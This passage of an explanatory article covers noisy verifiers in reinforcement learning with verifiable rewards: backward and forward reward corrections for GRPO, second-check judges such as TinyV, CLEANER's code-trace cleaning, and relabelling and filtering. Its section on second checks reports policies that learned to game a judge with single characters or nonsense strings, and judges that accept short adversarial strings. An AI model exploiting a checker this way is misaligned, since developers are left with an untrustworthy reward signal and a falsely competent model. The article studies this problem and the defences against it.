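corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, J is 0.7. An accepted answer then gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The verifier accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, so a correct answer averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. It accepts an incorrect answer 10% of the time, so an incorrect answer averages 0.

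Only the averages are right. A correct answer that the verifier rejects still earns −0.14, and the corrected rewards become more erratic as J shrinks:

| FPR | FNR | J | Accepted answer earns | Rejected answer earns | Standard deviation for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.33 | −1 | 1.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | −4 | 5 |

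To estimate a correct answer's average reward with a standard error of 0.1, a developer would need about 33 attempts in the first row and 2,500 in the last.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more attempts per question could substitute for a better verifier by averaging out random errors. The test used two small Qwen2.5 models and grade-school word problems, with planted errors. The gap in accuracy persisted even with many more attempts, and each increase helped less than the one before.

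The backward correction also has no effect in ordinary GRPO. Suppose the verifier accepts one of five attempts. With either raw or corrected rewards, the accepted attempt gets an advantage of +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. This is because subtracting the mean removes the correction's shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes its scaling. Both groups that developed these corrections for GRPO noticed this and changed the normalisation.

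El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, mostly used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, they divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been with correct rewards. They first flipped rewards at random on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. These are the final accuracies with Dr. GRPO for three of the five noise levels:

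| J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no errors) | 74.33 | – | 65.69 | – |
| 0.7 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 0.3 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 0.1 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

The correction helped in every row, but in Dr. GRPO it only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, so the update favours the same attempts as before. With a J of 0.7, it makes the reward count 43% more relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That may explain why the corrected Llama model beat the one trained without errors, which might also have done better with a weaker penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues instead suggest that the correction acts as a kind of regularisation.

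The next experiments used real reward models as graders. They estimated the graders' error rates on a held-out 20% of the training problems, about 1,500, with half of the correct answers altered to make them wrong. The corrected runs scored 2.3 to 6.7 points higher on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 points higher on programming problems. The method requires a set of labelled problems, which a developer could also use for training directly. The estimated FPR may also be off, since a policy's own mistakes can be more convincing than a correct answer with a number changed.

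The smaller gains could be due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran ordinary GRPO with the corrected rewards but without adjusting the standard deviation, and report that this version can do worse than no correction. By their own argument, it makes the same update as the full correction. But with one reward model, the two versions scored 72.82 and 76.47, a difference of 3.65 points that can only come from variation between runs. That is larger than the 2.65 points the full correction gained over the uncorrected run in the same comparison.

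### A correction that avoids the division

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived the same backward correction and a second one, the forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. It replaces the advantage with a fixed weight:

- FNR for an accepted answer
- FNR − 1 for a rejected answer

With an FNR of 20%, these weights are +0.2 for an accepted answer and −0.8 for a rejected one. A correct answer averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and an incorrect one, with an FPR of 10%, averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, training therefore leaves correct answers alone and makes incorrect ones less likely, which shifts probability to the correct ones. The FPR affects only how strongly training does this. The method doesn't divide by J, so the weights don't grow as the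 verifier gets worse.

To estimate the FNR during training, Cai and colleagues recheck a random sample of the rejected answers with a small language model. Suppose a rule accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. The small model rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and finds six correct, which suggests about 60 false negatives among the 600. The estimated FNR is then 60/(60 + 400), or 13%. The software smooths this estimate over recent steps. The method assumes that the rule accepts only correct answers and that the small model's verdicts are right.

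The forward weights equal the observed reward minus a constant, 1 − FNR. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update in theory, though it can matter in practice because of clipping and small samples. This fits their finding that a wrong FNR made little difference to the result. The forward correction also drops GRPO's group normalisation, which probably matters more. If a random error rejects one of 16 correct answers, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.87, while the forward correction gives it −0.8.

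Without the normalisation, a false label can add noise even when no attempt matches it. In that case GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction gives every attempt −0.8. These penalties cancel over many samples but not within one group of eight.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with a real rule-based checker. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, over five random seeds:

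| Model | Rule only | Rule with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The gain over the rule alone was 1.4 to 2.4 points. It was much larger when the planted errors depended on the answer's format, with the verifier rejecting 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training left the smallest Qwen model at 17.6, below its starting score of 20.3, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. But the corrected runs also used a different normalisation, and no run changed only the normalisation, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the correction.

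### One error rate for every question

Both methods apply the same error rates to every question. El Mansouri and colleagues let the rates vary by question in their theory, but they estimate one pair for the whole dataset because estimating them separately would take many checked answers per question. The theory also requires J to be positive on every question, which isn't the case when a question's label is false.

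In the earlier *Lion King* example, where one of eight attempts matched the false label "Kwaheri", J was −0.5. A correction based on the dataset's average J, which is positive, makes the push towards "Kwaheri" slightly stronger. Dividing by −0.5 would correctly reverse the push, but a developer would need to know that the label is false to do this, and could then just replace it.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes. With half of the labels wrong, it did no better than plain GRPO, even though they supplied the true error rate. They also tried four other changes to the algorithm, including *DAPO*'s method of skipping groups whose rewards are all equal. None consistently beat plain GRPO, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. *DAPO*'s method can't remove labels that match the model's mistakes, because those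 labels tend to produce mixed rewards within a group.

The result was the same with real annotation errors. On the BIRD database questions, models trained on the original labels with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected labels. Without the forward correction, the gap was 5.7 to 12.1 points.

Exploitable errors break the assumption in another way, because they make the false-positive rate depend on the answer. The rate rises as the policy learns what triggers the error, so an estimate made before training soon becomes useless. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either correction against such an error.

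### A second opinion on rejected answers

Rule-based checkers in mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, so a simple remedy is to recheck only the answers they reject. Xu and colleagues built *TinyV*, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to do this. It was trained on 159,000 examples to output "True" or "False" given the problem, the label and the answer. The model runs only when the rule rejects an answer, which keeps the extra training time to about 6%.

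*TinyV* raised average accuracy by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of this came from one of the four benchmarks, a set of 250 problems that the researchers had chosen because their answers are hard to check:

| Benchmark | Gain for Qwen2.5-7B | Gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-check problems | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH-500 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
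| Olympiad problems | +0.8 | −1.0 |

For the first model, the average gain on the other three benchmarks is only 0.2 points. The rule-based checker graded those three, so it may have missed some improvement. The checker was also known to make mistakes on the training problems. Cai and colleagues used ordinary training problems, and rechecks without the forward correction lowered the average for three of their four models. A second check probably helps most when the first rejects many correct answers, as exact match does with "North Queensland" for the North Queensland Cowboys.

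Huang and colleagues used a similar hybrid, with a general 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second check. The hybrid raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3, but training took 25.7% longer because the checking model wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. On general science questions, where the rule rejects over half of the correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

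Neither method reduces false positives, because the second check can only turn rejections into acceptances. It keeps the first checker's false positives and adds its own. Suppose the rule wrongly rejects 14% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. If the second check then accepts half of those rejected correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones, J rises from 0.86 to 0.91. This is an improvement if the new errors are random, but a policy may learn to trigger them. The rule can't prevent this, because every answer it rejects goes to the weaker judge.

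This happened when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their second checker to make it more accurate. The policy learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of nonsense. On one training set, the final policy scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for a policy trained with another checker. Before fine-tuning, the checker also accepted 23.6% of empty symbols in a separate test, but the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger policy would have. They recommend a checker that outputs only a verdict, without written reasoning. When they trained a policy with one such checker, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout.

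*TinyV* also outputs only a verdict, but Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-positive rate is unreported. They describe a more direct remedy, in which researchers searched a judge's own likely outputs for short strings that it wrongly accepted, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, this cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

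Second checks don't repair false labels either, because they compare the answer with the same label that the rule uses. A checker that works as intended will still reject "Rafiki" when the label is "Kwaheri".

### Cleaning the attempt

A successful attempt can contain bad steps even when the label is correct, and GRPO rewards those along with the good ones. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) addresses this for agents that write and run Python code while solving problems. Small models often write code that crashes, read the error message and try again. If the final answer is right, training makes both the broken code and the repair more likely.

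*CLEANER* edits the attempt before the update:

1. When a piece of code crashes, the agent sees the error message and gets up to three tries to correct it.
2. If a corrected version runs, the software goes back to the point of failure and removes the broken code and the error message.
3. If the two versions of the code are at least 50% similar, the software keeps the agent's original reasoning and swaps in the new code. Otherwise it replaces the reasoning too, since the old reasoning probably no longer fits.
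4. The software recalculates how probable the new code is without the error message in view, because the agent wrote it after seeing that message.

An agent that trains only on cleaned attempts might never learn to recover from an error, so the researchers cleaned only 70% of the attempts used to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

Adding *CLEANER*'s cleaning to otherwise identical training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 66.7% to 72.7% on AIME 2024, from 59.4% to 67.1% on AIME 2025 and from 56.9% to 60.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The larger model gained about 4 points on each of these tests. Neither model gained more than 0.2 points on the latest version of a programming benchmark.

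These figures overstate what the smaller model learned, because the repair mechanism was also running during the tests. With it switched off, the model scored 72.1% and 64.6% on the two AIME sets, which reduces the gains over the baseline to 5.4 and 5.2 points. The gains also depend on the learning rate. At half the rate, the baseline's score on AIME 2025 rose, and *CLEANER* led by only 0.9 points.

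*CLEANER* cleans the attempt but not the label. When the label is false, a correct answer still goes unrewarded and a wrong answer that matches the label is still rewarded. Cleaning also makes the attempt behind that wrong answer look more competent than it was. The method would be hard to apply to a search agent, because broken code produces an error message, whereas a bad search returns unhelpful pages. The closest equivalent for search agents is CalibAdv, which reduces the penalty on a search if successful attempts retrieved the same documents.

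### Relabelling and filtering

Gupta and Joshi found that relabelling was the only remedy that worked on wrong reference answers. It is also labour-intensive, since at least two researchers worked on each of Zhu and Kang's 600 database questions.

Choosing the right problems to relabel can reduce the cost. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used a model's most common answer as the label, a method that often ends in collapse. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. For programming tasks, 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict which tests would reward wrong code.

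A search agent's rollouts could guide relabelling in a similar way. If six of eight attempts answer "Rafiki" and the label gives a different answer, someone should check the label. This would catch many false labels on questions the model usually answers correctly, but it would miss the most dangerous ones, which match the model's usual mistake. Most attempts at those questions are graded correct, so the questions look easy.

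Filtering by success rate takes much less work, since it needs no new labels. The developer has the model try each question several times and drops the questions it always or never gets right. *CLEANER* applies this filter to its larger model, with eight attempts per question. That model trained in about two days, compared with four for the smaller model, and the paper attributes the difference mainly to the filter.

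A question on which every attempt scores zero may have a false label, an answer in a form that the checker rejects, or no supporting document in the corpus. It may also be sound but still too hard for the model. The filter can't distinguish these cases, because the scores are the same in all of them. In the *TinyV* experiments, about three in ten of the problems with only rejected attempts early in training had at least one attempt that was correct. A filter based on that rule-based checker would therefore have dropped many problems that the model could already solve.

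The filter would also drop many hard questions by chance. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, and at a success rate of 1% this rises to 92%. With the 256 attempts that Wan and colleagues made, the filter would almost never drop the first question and would drop the second 8% of the time. But that takes 32 times as much computation, and a filter applied once, before training, still removes questions that the model could have learned from later.

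Removing bad labels this way does little for accuracy, because GRPO already gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt scores zero. It mainly saves computation. The filter keeps the false labels that do harm, which are the ones that some attempts match.

A developer can also drop the questions whose answers are hard to check, but this may hurt performance more than the checker's mistakes do. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems with simple answers, such as plain numbers, and compared it with the model trained on hard-to-check problems using the same rule-based checker. The model trained on simple answers averaged 49.2%, while the other averaged 51.8% even though the checker rejected many of its correct answers. The two sets of problems came from different sources, so the form of the answers may not be the only reason for the gap.
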